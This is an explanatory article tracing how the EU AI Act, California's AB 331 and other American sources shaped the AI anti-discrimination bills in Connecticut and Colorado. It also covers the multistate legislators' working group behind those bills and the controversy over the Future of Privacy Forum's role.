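# The EU AI Act's influence on the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group's bills in Connecticut and Colorado

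## What are the working group, the two state bills and the EU AI Act?

In the spring of 2024, the legislatures of Connecticut and Colorado debated bills to stop artificial intelligence from discriminating against people who apply for jobs, loans, homes and other necessities. Senator James Maroney sponsored the Connecticut bill and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the Colorado bill. Both are Democrats and belonged to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (the "working group"), in which US state legislators compare and coordinate their AI bills. Each bill singled out "high-risk" AI systems and set separate duties for those who make them and those who use them. The AI Act, which the European Union was completing in the same months, also has both features, and opponents later called the state bills an import of European regulation.

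### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, was added in 2026. The second tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting strict requirements. Chatbots and image generators are in the third tier and carry disclosure duties, because people should know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a synthetic picture. Everything else, from spam filters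 to AI in video games, faces no new rules, and the Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in the EU in this last category.

The high-risk level matters most for the American bills. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product-safety law already requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The drafters had in mind systems such as the AI in a surgical robot. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections.

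The entries on that list are narrower than the headings suggest. According to the full text of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the employment entry covers software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. The essential services entry covers credit scoring but not fraud detection, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for other kinds of insurance. A system on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. A company that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so most tools that score job applicants probably don't qualify.

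The duties fall on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software company that sells a CV-sorting tool under its own brand is the provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is the deployer.

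For a high-risk system, the provider must:

- assess and reduce the risks, and use data good enough to limit discriminatory results;
- design the system for accuracy, cybersecurity, logging and human oversight;
- write technical documentation for the authorities and clear instructions for the deployer;
- put the system through a conformity assessment (a procedure that tests whether it meets the Act's requirements), affix the CE mark and register it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, a law firm's copy of the provider rules, details;
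- monitor the system once it is on the market.

The deployer's list, from the European Commission's *Article 26*, is shorter. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, where it controls them;
- watch how the system performs, suspend it if it becomes a risk, and report serious incidents;
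- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using such a system on them, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Under the EU AI Act, providers have heavier obligations than deployers and must meet most of them before first selling a system. The Act follows the approach of product safety law and uses the same CE mark that manufacturers put on toys.

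The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the timeline in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, negotiators for the member governments and the European Parliament reached political agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Council, which represents the governments, formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Connecticut's Senate had voted on its bill in April 2024, and Colorado's governor had signed his state's bill four days before the Council's vote. Both states therefore acted before the Act was in force, but they could have borrowed from the Commission's proposal, which had been public for three years.

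The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set their start for 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products. Six days before the first of those dates, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to its preamble, the start was delayed because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

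### The working group

The group grew out of an earlier effort on privacy. Congress has never passed a comprehensive consumer-privacy law, and the states have written their own. Rodriguez sponsored Colorado's 2021 law, the third in the country. In the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he recalled that Maroney, who had been trying for a couple of years to pass a privacy bill in Connecticut, got in touch to ask how Colorado had managed it. Connecticut passed its own law a year later, other states followed, and the sponsors kept sharing notes about definitions and pitfalls. By Rodriguez's account, some of them started talking about AI in 2022.

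David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the same episode, explained why the legislators wanted to coordinate early. In the first years of state privacy law, legislators had worked from different concepts and definitions, while lobbyists travelled the country pleading with them not to break the system. Stauss thought it was close to a miracle that the resulting laws fit together at all. With AI, the legislators hoped to agree on basic terms first, beginning with the definition of "AI".

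The group had little public presence for its first two years. Maroney told a reporter in May 2023 that he planned to convene it, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Ahead of the 2024 sessions, IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* still described it as an "informal group" that worked with the Future of Privacy Forum, the Washington think tank that convened it. The formal announcement and a web page came only in October 2024, after the legislatures had dealt with both bills.

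The working group is a forum for discussion and has no power to pass laws. Membership was open to any state legislator or public official and their staff. When the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced the group, it named eleven people on the steering committee that chose the topics: Maroney as chair, Rodriguez and five other Democrats, three Republicans, and an official of California's privacy regulator. Some sessions included outside experts, while others admitted only lawmakers and staff. Rodriguez described the early meetings as something like a course, in which academics, think tanks and people from industry explained how AI works and where they thought it was not ready for use. Companies could also put their case more formally. In January 2025, Bethany Abbate addressed the group on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association (*Testimony of Bethany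 Abbate*, 2025).

The group endorses no model bill. In an open letter that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published in late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states wrote that they would release draft models for the 2025 sessions. They added that a model by particular members "does not imply endorsement by any other member" of the group or its steering committee. The working group's bills are therefore bills that members wrote with help from the group's discussions. Rodriguez said that his bill started in the multistate group, as part of an attempt to find uniform definitions for use across the country.

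It is unclear how many legislators take part. In October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum put the number at over 200, from more than 45 states. In January 2026, Rodriguez put it at "about 30 legislators". The gap may partly reflect the different dates, since the Forum had withdrawn almost a year before he spoke. Rodriguez was also describing meetings every two weeks with moderators from Princeton University. Princeton CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* says that Princeton's gatherings are by invitation only, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* treated them as the work of a new group. Rodriguez may have been counting only the members of that smaller group.

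A decline in membership cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the lower number is older than the higher one. Soon after Colorado's bill became law in May 2024, the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traced it to a bipartisan workgroup of "about 30 state lawmakers". Pluribus News put even the initial cohort at more than 60. The larger figures most likely include everyone on the roster, while the smaller one includes only regular participants. The smaller figure is the better guide for the 2024 bills, since the group announced its 200 members five months after Colorado's bill became law.

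### The bills in Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) and Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 share a small set of terms. National Law Review's *All Eyes on AI* (2024) summarises the Colorado text as follows. A *consequential decision* has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI system is *high-risk* if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The *developer* builds the system or substantially modifies it, and the *deployer* uses it. Both must use reasonable care to protect consumers from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system.

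The Colorado bill would have required the developer of the CV-sorting tool to give employers a summary of the training data and an account of the tool's limits and known risks of discrimination. Employers would have had to run a risk-management programme and, at least once a year, complete an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. They would also have had to tell applicants about the tool and give rejected applicants the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, with narrow exceptions, an appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could have sued. Employers with 50 or fewer staff could have skipped the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as using the tool as its developer intended.

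Maroney's bill had a similar core and many other provisions. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) lists measures including criminal penalties for sexual and electoral deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content, and a "Citizens Academy" to train people in using AI. One committee approved the bill unanimously and another by 29 to 6. The Senate passed it on 24 April 2024 by 24 votes to 12, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against.

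The more serious opposition came from the sponsor's own party. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, thought the bill was premature and would endanger Connecticut's technology sector, and that the issue should be left to Congress or to many states acting together. He could stop the bill without a veto. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* reports that Matt Ritter, the speaker of the House, warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless the bill met the administration's concerns. Maroney's late cuts did not go far enough, and SB 2 died in the House without a vote, under the threat of Lamont's veto. Industry was also divided. Microsoft and IBM backed the bill, the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, and Google, according to Maroney, had moved from opposed to neutral.

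Maroney tried again the next year. According to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), the new SB 2 put more weight on disclosure and would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI and when AI was helping make a consequential decision about them. The Senate passed the bill in May 2025, but it died in the House once more.

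Colorado moved faster. According to the Workforce Bulletin, the Senate passed Rodriguez's bill on 3 May 2024 and the House on 8 May. The margins were 28 to 7 and 41 to 22, and The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that half a dozen House Democrats voted no. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, had much the same worry as Lamont, that the rules would hold back a young industry, but he signed the bill on 17 May. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he told lawmakers in a letter that he was signing "with reservations", and urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. He also invited Congress to replace the law with a national one. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature delayed it and then replaced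 it before it took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026.

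## Which parts of the state bills come from the EU AI Act, and which from American law?

Colorado's act and Connecticut's bill took their basic structure from American law, mainly from a 2023 California bill that never passed. The drafters then added passages from the EU AI Act, some almost word for word. Most of these passages settle details, such as which systems are exempt and when a company must repeat an assessment. Colorado's bill contained far more of these passages when Rodriguez introduced it than when Polis signed it.

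Similar wording is better evidence of borrowing than similar ideas, especially where a phrase is unusual or has a settled meaning only in EU law. Legislators on both continents were worried about the same hiring and lending software, so they could have reached similar ideas independently.

### Passages that follow the EU Act

The table compares the official English text of the AI Act, from the Council of the EU, with Colorado's enacted law, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

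| Subject | EU AI Act | Colorado's act | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for minor tasks | Art. 6(3)(a): "a narrow procedural task" | "a narrow procedural task" | None |
| Exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions | Art. 6(3)(c): "deviations from prior decision-making patterns", with "proper human review" | "deviations from prior decision-making patterns", with "sufficient human review" | One adjective |
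| Systems that keep learning | Art. 43(4): excuses changes planned at "the initial conformity assessment" | Excuses changes planned at "an initial impact assessment" | The deployer does the planning instead of the provider |
| Risk management | Art. 9(2): "a continuous iterative process" over the system's life cycle | "an iterative process" over the system's life cycle | The duty moves from provider to deployer |
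| Research before release | Art. 2(8): exempts it until the system is "placed on the market or put into service", except for real-world testing | Exempts it until the system is "placed on the market, deployed, or put into service", with the same exception | Adds "deployed" |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Art. 50(1): not required if obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person | Not required if "obvious to a reasonable person" | An American legal standard replaces the EU's |

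The passage on systems that keep learning is the clearest case of copying. Both laws require a new assessment after a substantial modification, which would be unworkable for software that changes a little every day. The EU therefore exempts changes that the provider planned from the start and described in the technical documentation it must write for the authorities. Colorado exempts changes that the deployer planned from the start and that appear in "technical documentation", but its act mentions such documentation nowhere else and doesn't require anyone to write it. The switch from provider to deployer also fits badly, because an employer that buys a hiring tool will seldom know in advance how the vendor's software will change.

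The research exemption also has traces of the EU AI Act. It uses "placed on the market" and "put into service", terms from EU product law that the AI Act defines but Colorado's act does not.

Rodriguez's original bill in the Colorado General Assembly required the risk-management process to be "planned and run throughout the entire life cycle" of the system, with "regular, systematic review and updates". This is almost identical to Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act. Someone later rewrote the middle of the sentence but kept the ending, so the enacted version requires regular and systematic review twice. The drafters must have worked from a later text than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had neither "planned" nor "review" in this sentence.

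Colorado took the EU AI Act's exemptions without their conditions. The Act denies the exemptions to systems that profile people and requires companies that rely on them to register.

One phrase seems to come from a version of the AI Act that never became law. Colorado required developers to describe how they examined the "suitability of data sources, possible biases, and appropriate mitigation". Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments, which covered foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), required measures to examine "the suitability of the data sources and possible biases and appropriate mitigation". Negotiators later replaced that article, and the final Act words its data-quality rules differently. The exemptions in the table, however, entered the Act only in negotiations after Parliament's amendments. The state drafters, or whoever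 supplied their text, therefore seem to have drawn on at least two versions of the Act.

### What Colorado borrowed and then dropped

Rodriguez's original bill had all four of the EU's exemptions. Besides the two that survived, it exempted systems that improve the result of finished human work and systems that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The preparatory exemption could have been broad, since a vendor might have argued that a program that ranks applicants only prepares for a recruiter's choice.

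The original bill also regulated general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers would have needed a copyright policy and a detailed summary of the training content, as Article 53 of the AI Act requires. They would also have had to explain what the model was "designed to optimize for and the relevance of the different parameters". Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists the technical details that developers of such models must record, has the same wording apart from the American spelling. For synthetic images, sound and text, the bill called for marks in a "machine-readable format" and for technical solutions that were "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". Article 50(2) uses the same four adjectives in the same order.

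These duties were gone by the final vote, but the drafters had also added European text. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), an undated amendment for the Senate Judiciary Committee, cut the preparatory exemption and added the passage on systems that keep learning. Whoever prepared it was evidently still consulting the AI Act while the bill was moving through the legislature.

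### Connecticut's drafts

Connecticut had begun borrowing from the AI Act by 21 February 2024, when the General Assembly's General Law Committee filed its draft of *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft defines a general-purpose AI model as a system that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into "a variety of downstream applications or systems". Article 3(63) of the AI Act has the same elements in the same order. Both definitions exclude models still in research, development or prototyping.

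The February draft also contains the phrase from Parliament's Article 28b, and part of its definition of a substantial modification comes from the EU AI Act. A change to a generative system counted as substantial if it "affects compliance" or alters the system's purpose, which are the two tests in Article 3(23). In the Act, "compliance" means compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, but Connecticut's definition does not specify what the system has to comply with.

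### The definition of an AI system

Both states define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The AI Act's definition is nearly the same, but so is that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU aligned its own with the revised version.

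The OECD is the likelier source of this definition. The AI Act includes "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment" in the definition itself, while the OECD puts both in a second sentence. A drafter could get the states' text by copying only the OECD's first sentence, but would have had to cut words from the middle of the AI Act's version. Connecticut's Senate later added that a system "may vary in its level of autonomy and adaptiveness", which is closer to the OECD's second sentence than to the EU's wording. The EU and the states probably both took this definition from the OECD, although Rodriguez has said that definitions came from the EU.

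### The American sources

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the California bill, Assembly Bill 331, in January 2023. It regulated "automated decision tools", meaning AI developed and marketed to make consequential decisions or to be a "controlling factor" in them. Connecticut's February draft repeats this definition almost exactly, and a few lines later defines a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" by much the same test. It uses "automated decision tool" to define algorithmic discrimination and "high-risk artificial intelligence system" to set out the duties. The committee's next version, which the Connecticut General Assembly reprinted on 23 April, drops "automated decision tool" and uses California's test to define "high-risk". So the test came from California, while the label probably came from the EU, though a federal bill of 2019 had already used the phrase "high-risk automated decision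 systems".

The separation of developers from deployers may well come from California too. AB 331 gave each group its own duties and required both to carry out yearly impact assessments. It used the word "deployer" when the EU's draft still used "user", a term Parliament proposed changing to "deployer" only in June 2023. So one of the two features that make the state bills look most European had an American model. The Connecticut General Assembly's 2025 bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, also took its examples of consequential decisions from AB 331, including "automated task allocation" at work and software that detects cheating by students.

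The definition of algorithmic discrimination comes from the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding statement of October 2022. The Blueprint used the term for automated systems that contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" on people because of race, sex, age and other protected traits. California's AB 331 adapted the definition and added limited English proficiency and reproductive health. Connecticut's draft includes both additions, so the wording must have come through California. Colorado changed "unjustified" to "unlawful", which ties the term more closely to existing civil rights law.

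One of the most important changes to the scope of the bills, the replacement of California's "controlling factor" test, came out of an American argument. Scherer (2024), in testimony for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that an employer could escape the law by asserting that its tool did not control the decision. People affected by the tool might not know that it existed and so could not challenge the claim. He pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit and which few companies seemed to be obeying. He proposed covering any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision. Colorado settled on "substantial factor", defined as one that "assists in making" the decision and could alter its outcome.

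The bills' threshold for a consequential decision, a "legal or similarly significant effect", comes from state privacy laws. Those laws let people opt out of profiling that leads to decisions with such effects, and Colorado's act requires deployers to tell people about that right. The privacy laws echo Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts fully automated decisions. The phrase is therefore European in origin, but it was part of American law before the AI Act existed.

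The duty of reasonable care comes from American negligence law. Under both bills, a company that met the specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The AI Act has no such general duty, and each of its requirements binds a company separately. For the content of a risk programme, both states referred companies to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a US federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado added an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their own violations.

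### When the European wording arrived

The dates show that the two bills influenced each other. Connecticut's draft appeared in February 2024, after EU negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 but before Parliament approved the text, which European Sources Online dates to 13 March 2024. The draft has the general-purpose definition but lacks the four exemptions and the "iterative process". Rodriguez's bill has all three. He introduced it four weeks after Parliament's vote, on 10 April according to Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

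Connecticut's Senate then amended its bill on 17 April and again on 24 April, according to Open States' *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The text printed on 23 April is misleading, because it appears to be the committee's earlier version without the first amendment. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, reported in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) that the bill still had the "controlling factor" test after the first amendment. A week later, CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) described a bill with the "substantial factor" test and a risk programme that had to be an "iterative process", "planned, implemented and regularly and systematically reviewed and updated". Colorado's final act uses the same words. The European sentence therefore appeared first in Colorado's bill, but the reworded version was in Connecticut's bill before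 Colorado's Senate voted on 3 May. The sponsors were either copying from each other or working from a common draft.

It is less clear when Connecticut adopted the exemptions. CBIA's summary of the bill that passed the Senate mentions none, but it is short and concentrates on the burdens for business. They were certainly in the bill by early 2025, when Maroney's new version had the same two as Colorado's act, along with the passage on systems that keep learning. An amendment from the Connecticut General Assembly later that year also contains examples. It exempts software that "classifies incoming documents into categories", finds duplicates among a large number of applications, or improves the language of documents already drafted. All three examples are in recital 53 of the AI Act, so by then the drafters were using the Act's explanatory preamble as well as its articles.

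### What the states left out

Neither state adopted the EU's list of banned AI practices, although Connecticut's bill would have made some deepfakes a crime. Neither required a conformity assessment, a CE mark or an entry in a public register. A developer could have put a high-risk system on sale in Colorado without first showing that it met any technical standard. EU authorities can order a system off the market, while Colorado's attorney general would have had to sue under the state's law on unfair trade practices.

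The bills also address a narrower range of harms than the AI Act, since their duty of care covers only discrimination. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights in general, and it requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A hiring tool that gave every applicant a random score would fail the EU's accuracy requirement, but it would not discriminate against any protected group.

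The EU and Colorado also define high-risk systems differently. The EU relies on a list of intended uses, including policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Colorado's act depends on what a system does in use, and covers decisions about housing and legal services, which have no entry of their own on the EU's list.

### A résumé-screening tool under both laws

Suppose a private retailer with 200 employees buys software that scores résumés, and its recruiters interview only the highest-scoring applicants. The software is high-risk under both the EU AI Act and the Colorado act. In the EU, it falls under the employment entry in Annex III, and the exemptions do not apply because it profiles applicants. In Colorado, the score is a substantial factor because it is a basis for an employment decision. National Law Review concluded that employers "will almost certainly be deployers" under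 the Colorado act.

The software company would find it harder to comply in the EU, where it would have to meet the requirements for providers before its first sale, although it may carry out the conformity assessment for hiring tools itself. In Colorado, it would have to give the retailer information about the tool, publish a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination, and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

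Colorado would require more of the retailer on impact assessments than the AI Act would. The retailer would have to complete one every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the tool. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which, as adopted in 2024, would not apply to this retailer. It binds only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The retailer would probably still need a data protection assessment under the GDPR, and Colorado would have accepted an assessment written for another law if it was similar enough in scope.

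Colorado's act would also give rejected applicants more than EU law does. They could correct errors and appeal, and they would learn how much the tool contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from. The AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the tool's role, but no right of appeal. The GDPR provides for human review only if the decision was fully automated, which is doubtful here because recruiters make the final choice.

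Colorado's small-business exemption was limited to employers that had fewer than 50 full-time staff and, among other conditions, did not train the system on their own data. Connecticut's Senate had approved a similar exemption. CBIA expected employers to fine-tune hiring software with their own data, so it doubted that the exemption would help. Exempt employers in Colorado would still have had to notify applicants, explain rejections and hear appeals.

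## How did European ideas reach the state legislators?

Drafts of the AI Act were online, so anyone could copy it without a contact in Brussels. EU officials also briefed the working group, and Rodriguez has said that his bill took definitions from the Act. The public evidence narrows down who could have put the European passages into the bills, but does not show who did.

### What the sponsors said

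The most direct account comes from Rodriguez, who joined other state lawmakers in a LinkedIn discussion in late May 2024, within days of Polis signing the Colorado bill. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported the discussion. The lawmakers said they had wanted the EU's input because a primary goal of the working group was interoperability, meaning rules similar enough that a company could comply in several places without starting afresh in each. Rodriguez described the thinking as "well the EU is doing it, so we can do it".

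That remark could mean that Colorado set out to follow the European rules, or only that the EU had proved that a legislature could regulate AI at all. The context favours the first reading, since the lawmakers were explaining why they had wanted to hear from the EU.

In his second, more specific statement, on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast in January 2026, he said that the drafters had looked at the AI Act and taken "some of the definitions from there", though he didn't say which ones. By then, critics had been attacking such bills as European for a year, so he had little to gain from exaggerating how much the drafters had borrowed. The clearest borrowings are in the exemptions and procedural rules.

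In 2026 he said he wanted definitions that could be uniform across the United States, whereas the lawmakers in 2024 had talked about compatibility with Europe. A finished European text could serve both purposes, because it would give the states common wording that global companies already had to learn. Rodriguez also thought companies tend to adopt the strictest rule and apply it everywhere. He gave the example of cookie notices, which many Americans saw online before their own states had privacy laws.

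The evidence about Maroney's thinking is less direct. ArnoldIT's *AItoAI Interviews Connecticut Senator James Maroney* (2024) summarises an interview in which he argued for a "risk-based approach", with less attention to an AI service that gives holiday information than to one that evaluates employees. The AI Act takes the same approach, but it is so common in regulation that he could have got it elsewhere. The wording of Connecticut's February draft is much better evidence of European influence.

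### The presentations by EU officials

According to Miller, the lawmakers also said that the working group had heard multiple presentations from EU officials. This is strong evidence of direct contact because the lawmakers belonged to the group. The Future of Privacy Forum's web page on how the group worked, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, lists "global and domestic regulators" among the kinds of speakers invited, which is consistent with the lawmakers' account.

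Miller's article does not name the officials, date their presentations or describe what they covered. The dates would help show which EU ideas the officials could have passed on. Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maroney reported that dozens of lawmakers from more than half the states met in the autumn of 2023 to learn about AI. A European speaker at those meetings could have explained the idea of a high-risk system, but not the terms of the final deal, which EU negotiators did not reach until December. A speaker in March 2024 could have supplied the exemptions that appeared in Rodriguez's bill a few weeks later.

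Outside speakers sometimes argued for particular provisions. When Connecticut and Texas were considering AI bills, Kara Williams of EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, urged the working group to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, avoid loopholes and let individuals sue. It is unclear whether the EU officials made similar recommendations or only explained their own law.

### The EU's work in California

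Far more is known about the EU's contacts with California, but most of that evidence does not concern the working group. In 2022 the EU opened an office in San Francisco, led by Gerard de Graaf, a European Commission official who had worked on the AI Act. His job was to promote EU technology policy and strengthen cooperation with Silicon Valley. Miller reported that by May 2024 the office had a map of the 43 states where legislators had introduced AI bills that year. It must have known of the bills in Connecticut and Colorado, but it had recently concentrated on Sacramento, California's capital.

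De Graaf testified there on 27 February 2024, before a committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 331 gave the Connecticut and Colorado bills much of their structure. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he said that the EU had wanted its law to be "a model for the rest of the world to follow", as the GDPR had been, and that officials in Brussels were following California's bills closely.

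Much of de Graaf's advice was about how to define AI. Some of the Californian bills covered only systems with objectives set by humans, and he wanted them to include objectives that a system develops for itself. For example, a self-driving car may be programmed to obey traffic rules but learn on its own to save fuel. He also wanted the definition to require inference, to exclude simple tools such as a spreadsheet's sum function. For both reasons he recommended the OECD's latest definition, which his slides showed alongside the EU's (de Graaf, 2024).

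The states' definition is closer to the OECD's wording than to the EU's. It could still reflect some European influence, because a state that followed de Graaf's advice would have used the OECD's wording.

Connecticut's committee had filed its draft six days before the hearing, so the hearing cannot explain the state's borrowings. De Graaf's slides also do not contain the unusual passages that later appeared in Colorado's bill. They mention the exemption for research in general terms, but not the exemptions for narrow procedural tasks or for detecting patterns in past decisions.

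Contacts in Sacramento soon became frequent. A CalMatters article republished by Piedmont Exedra reported that de Graaf's visit in April 2024 was at least the sixth by EU officials in two months. His office had worked with Bauer-Kahan and Senator Tom Umberg on the definition of AI, and lawyers for the state Senate's judiciary committee had met many times with EU officials. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, also said the San Francisco office was instrumental in arranging meetings with legislators.

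De Graaf was advising on three California bills: Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, on discrimination by automated systems; Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, on the safety of AI models; and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, on watermarks for AI-generated images and videos. De Graaf told CalMatters that the three together probably covered "70-80%" of what the AI Act covers, and Miller gives the figure as about 80%. This was a rough estimate of how much the subjects overlapped, and De Graaf's job was to encourage such overlap. It does not measure how much text California copied, and it does not include the bills in Connecticut or Colorado.

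He also called the relationship "a two-way street", in which each side learned from the other. The EU could plausibly have taken the word "deployer" from California, since AB 331 used it first, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

European advice could have reached the working group from California through people involved in both. The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, spoke regularly with EU officials, including de Graaf. One of its policy officials, Maureen Mahoney, was on the working group's steering committee by October 2024. At the February hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin praised Bauer-Kahan for engaging with lawmakers in other states. These connections do not show that anyone passed European text to the group. AB 331 also predated the series of meetings in Sacramento by more than a year.

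Members of the working group later made their own contacts in Europe. Senator Michael Moore's *State Legislators Visit Europe for AI Policy Exchange* (2025) reports that Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia legislator on the steering committee, joined a trip to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. The trip took place a year and a half after Colorado enacted its law. The delegation met Commission staff and members of the European and French parliaments, according to GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

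### The dispute over the Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum ran the group's meetings and helped find its speakers, so critics suspected that European ideas reached the legislators through it. In February 2025 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the Forum's role was, in many ways, "to facilitate the export of European technology regulation to American state legislatures".

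Ball noted that the Forum was prominent in the EU. Nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, often using identical language. Forum staff had written broadly supportive opinion pieces about the bills, and legislators had publicly thanked them. Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the work, but he found it hard to believe that the Forum had been entirely neutral.

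The Future of Privacy Forum described itself as a "neutral facilitator". It said on its web page that the legislators on the steering committee chose the topics and speakers, and that the Forum typically did not endorse particular bills. On 25 February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, responded to what he called inaccurate claims by critics of state AI legislation. He wrote that the Forum did not "work to import European-style regulation into US states" and that it agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in America.

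Polonetsky also said that over 90 per cent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, and that the government grants mentioned in an opinion piece paid for other work, including training on cross-border data flows. The Forum had played no role in the Texas AI bill sponsored by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, who had worked with a conservative think tank instead. Polonetsky nevertheless announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group, because he did not want misperceptions about the group to damage the Forum's non-partisan reputation.

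The Future of Privacy Forum was less detached than its description of itself suggests. *Setting the Stage* called Connecticut's SB 2 "groundbreaking" and said the Forum looked forward to working with Maroney and others to refine the framework. In a report on state bills from 2023 and 2024, the Forum wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". It therefore favoured the general approach and had opportunities to influence the details, but none of this shows that it supplied European text.

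The identical language is also weak evidence of the Forum's influence, since the legislators shared their work with one another. In January 2025, the group invited public comments on a "High-Risk AI" framework based on legislation that Maroney and Rodriguez had drafted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025). Ball's most striking example was a Virginia bill with all four of the EU's exemptions. Colorado had enacted only two, so Virginia's drafters must have used another source, such as the AI Act itself, Rodriguez's original bill or a draft that circulated in the group. They could have found any of these without the Forum's help.

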